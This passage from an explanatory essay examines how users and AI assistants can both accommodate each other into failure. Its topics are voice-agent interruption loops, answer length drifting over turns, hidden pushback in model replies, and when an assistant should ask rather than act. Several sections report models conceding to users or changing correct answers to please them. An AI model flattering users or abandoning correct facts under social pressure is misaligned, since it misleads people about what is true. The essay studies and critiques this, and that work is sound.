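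A robot that expects the person to be teaching it reasons that someone who wanted the mixed design would have put a block on top to make this clear. It therefore takes the block at the side as a signal and builds the side-only design. The table shows how often each pairing builds the right design if people want the side-only design 20 per cent of the time.

| | Person merely acting | Person teaching |
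|---|---|---|
| **Robot expects ordinary action** | 80% | 80% |
| **Robot expects teaching** | 60% | 100% |

These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking, since the worst result comes from expecting teaching when there is none. But the robot that scores 80 per cent always builds the more popular design, so anyone who wants the other one fails every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that an assistant should give people a way to communicate any goal, even if it doesn't know whether they will use it. Their proof covers only tasks in which people can signal each goal without any penalty, and they tested the idea only on blocks. The example still suggests that an assistant should give an unusual request more weight than its expectations alone would justify.

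### Misreading the assistant

Users can also misinterpret an assistant. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when language models disagree with a false statement, the disagreement is often hidden among affirming phrases. In a study with 300 people, the structure and wording of the disagreement were related to how well it corrected participants' beliefs.

In an extreme case from Lee's results, the model OLMo-2 7B opened 80 per cent of its replies to pushback by conceding to the user, but it abandoned only about 20 per cent of its correct answers. Someone who read only the first line of a reply would often wrongly think the model had changed its answer. The results don't show that users respond to these concessions by changing what they ask for.

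### When both speakers stop and start again

Spoken conversation is the closest match to the corridor, because two people can speak at once and stop at once. This happens most clearly on video calls, where a delay keeps each person from hearing the other immediately. In *Whose turn is it anyway?*, Seuren, Wherton and colleagues (2021) studied 25 medical video consultations using recordings from both ends of each call.

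In one exchange, a patient was telling a nurse how back pain affected him, and both began to speak after a silence. Each was partway through a sentence before hearing the other, so both stopped. The patient apologized, and the nurse told him to go on. He started again, but because of the audio delay she heard nothing for half a second and prompted him again. He heard her prompt while he was speaking and stopped. The nurse then waited through a full second of silence, and his next attempt succeeded. They took 12.7 seconds to settle whose turn it was.

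Here both people accommodated each other, and both had to start again because of it. Of 172 overlaps that involved the delay, 147 ended quickly when one person dropped out, and only 15 involved as many failed attempts as this one. The researchers suggest that a delay of about 100 milliseconds hardly matters, while 700 milliseconds causes regular trouble. *Video Consultations Between Patients and Clinicians* found that 84 of 151 cases of problems with delay occurred in only 4 consultations.

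A voice assistant can produce the same pattern. Lorikeet's *If your voice AI can't wait, it can't listen* describes calls in which the company's agent and a customer start speaking together, both stop, and both start again, up to five times. This is the only direct account here of a person and an assistant repeatedly giving way to each other. It comes from a company that sells voice agents, and it gives no indication of how often the problem occurs.

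Other studies show how such a loop could begin. *People Making Conversation* (2026) found that GPT Realtime, a voice system from OpenAI, started talking during 5 per cent of users' pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds, but during 69 per cent of those longer than 2.5 seconds. Its reply takes about a second to arrive, so someone who pauses to think may resume speaking just as the reply starts. Lorikeet notes that its callers tend to be older people who pause more often.

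A faster connection wouldn't necessarily help. *InteractionBench* (2026) tested GPT-Live, which users heard stay silent through 23 of 30 pauses. The server's timings, which exclude a delay of about 1.5 seconds, show that it spoke during 28 of them. The delay had moved most of its early replies to after the user had finished. On a faster connection, the same system would interrupt more unless its designers also taught it to wait.

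Tests of voice systems usually measure only what the machine does. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tests whether a system stops promptly when a user interrupts and carries on when the user only says something like "uh-huh". It doesn't include a user who yields in return, so a system that always stopped promptly for interruptions would do well on that part of the test but could still get stuck with a polite caller who also stopped.

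### Why a conversation differs from a corridor

An obvious objection is that people and assistants take turns in writing, so they can't both step aside at once. This rules out the simplest oscillation. In the earlier example of two friends with different walking speeds, they swapped speeds because both made a full correction at the same moment. If one friend adjusts first and the other responds to the new speed, a gap of *d* becomes

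(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*d*,

where *a* and *b* are the shares of the gap that each corrects. If the first makes a full correction, the gap is already closed and the other has nothing to do. As long as neither corrects more than the whole gap, they never overshoot. Taking turns doesn't prevent drift, though. Alice and her assistant took turns throughout, and each responded sensibly to a message that already reflected the other's influence.

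Alice can also write that she would like more detail, and that one sentence could undo the drift. This is a good reason to expect fewer failures than in a corridor, where walkers rarely speak. But she or the assistant has to suspect a problem first, and Alice thinks she already knows what the assistant can offer. If the assistant asks a leading question, such as whether a short answer is all right, she may say yes to be agreeable.

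The user also has authority over the goal. The assistant has no dinner plans of its own, so it should be clear that the assistant gives way. Their different roles break the symmetry seen in the corridor example. But the user's authority only helps if she uses it, and Alice kept asking for less than she wanted. Her authority also doesn't extend to facts, so an assistant that changes a correct sum to suit her isn't serving her goal.

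### Designs that could prevent the failure

An assistant could state the preference it has inferred. For example, it could tell Alice that it kept the answer short because her message was brief, and offer to expand it. She would then know that the assistant had guessed what length she wanted and could write more. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested part of this idea. They added a program that uses past interactions to rewrite a user's messages as explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the drop in models' performance in long conversations. But the program passes its interpretation to the model rather than to the user, so the test doesn't show whether users would correct a wrong one.

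An assistant can also keep to a default until the user says otherwise. In the heat pump example, an assistant that stopped shortening its answers would remove the drift, however accommodating Alice was. But it is difficult to make a model keep to its answers without also making it resist correction. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason, which had no measurable effect. Altering the model's internal activity stopped it from abandoning correct answers, but also nearly stopped it from correcting wrong ones. Both trials used short replies about facts, so a default for length or tone might be easier to maintain.

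When Lorikeet's voice agent detects repeated interruptions, it stays silent until the customer speaks. This breaks the symmetry by giving the customer priority, but a customer who is also waiting would hear only silence. *Voice-Light* (2026) uses time limits instead. When the user starts speaking, the assistant fades out and pauses within half a second, but keeps its reply ready. It resumes if the user makes only a brief sound, and gives up the turn if the user continues for 0.9 seconds.

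An assistant could also ask one question and then commit to an action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a program that compares the expected value of asking a question with that of acting immediately. It looks one question ahead, assuming that it will act as soon as it has the answer.

As a simplified example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Alice wants a short answer. The right length is worth 1 to her, the wrong length is worth 0, and a question or correction subtracts 0.1.

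| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Writes a short answer, with no chance of correction | 0.70 |
| Asks first | 0.90 |
| Writes a short answer, and Alice always corrects a wrong guess | 0.97 |
| Writes a short answer, and Alice corrects a wrong guess half the time | 0.84 |

If Alice reliably corrects wrong guesses, the assistant does best to act on its guess. If she would correct fewer than about three-quarters of them, it should ask first. Asking is therefore more useful relative to acting on a default when the user is accommodating, because such a user is less likely to correct the assistant.

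Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these hidden preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when the user could correct its answers, as the calculation suggests it should, while the other methods asked more.

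These results support asking selectively, but every user was a language model whose instructions stated its intent. In the test with corrections, the model was supposed to object whenever an answer missed that intent. Real users like Alice may stay quiet, and whether an assistant should ask or act depends on how often they do.
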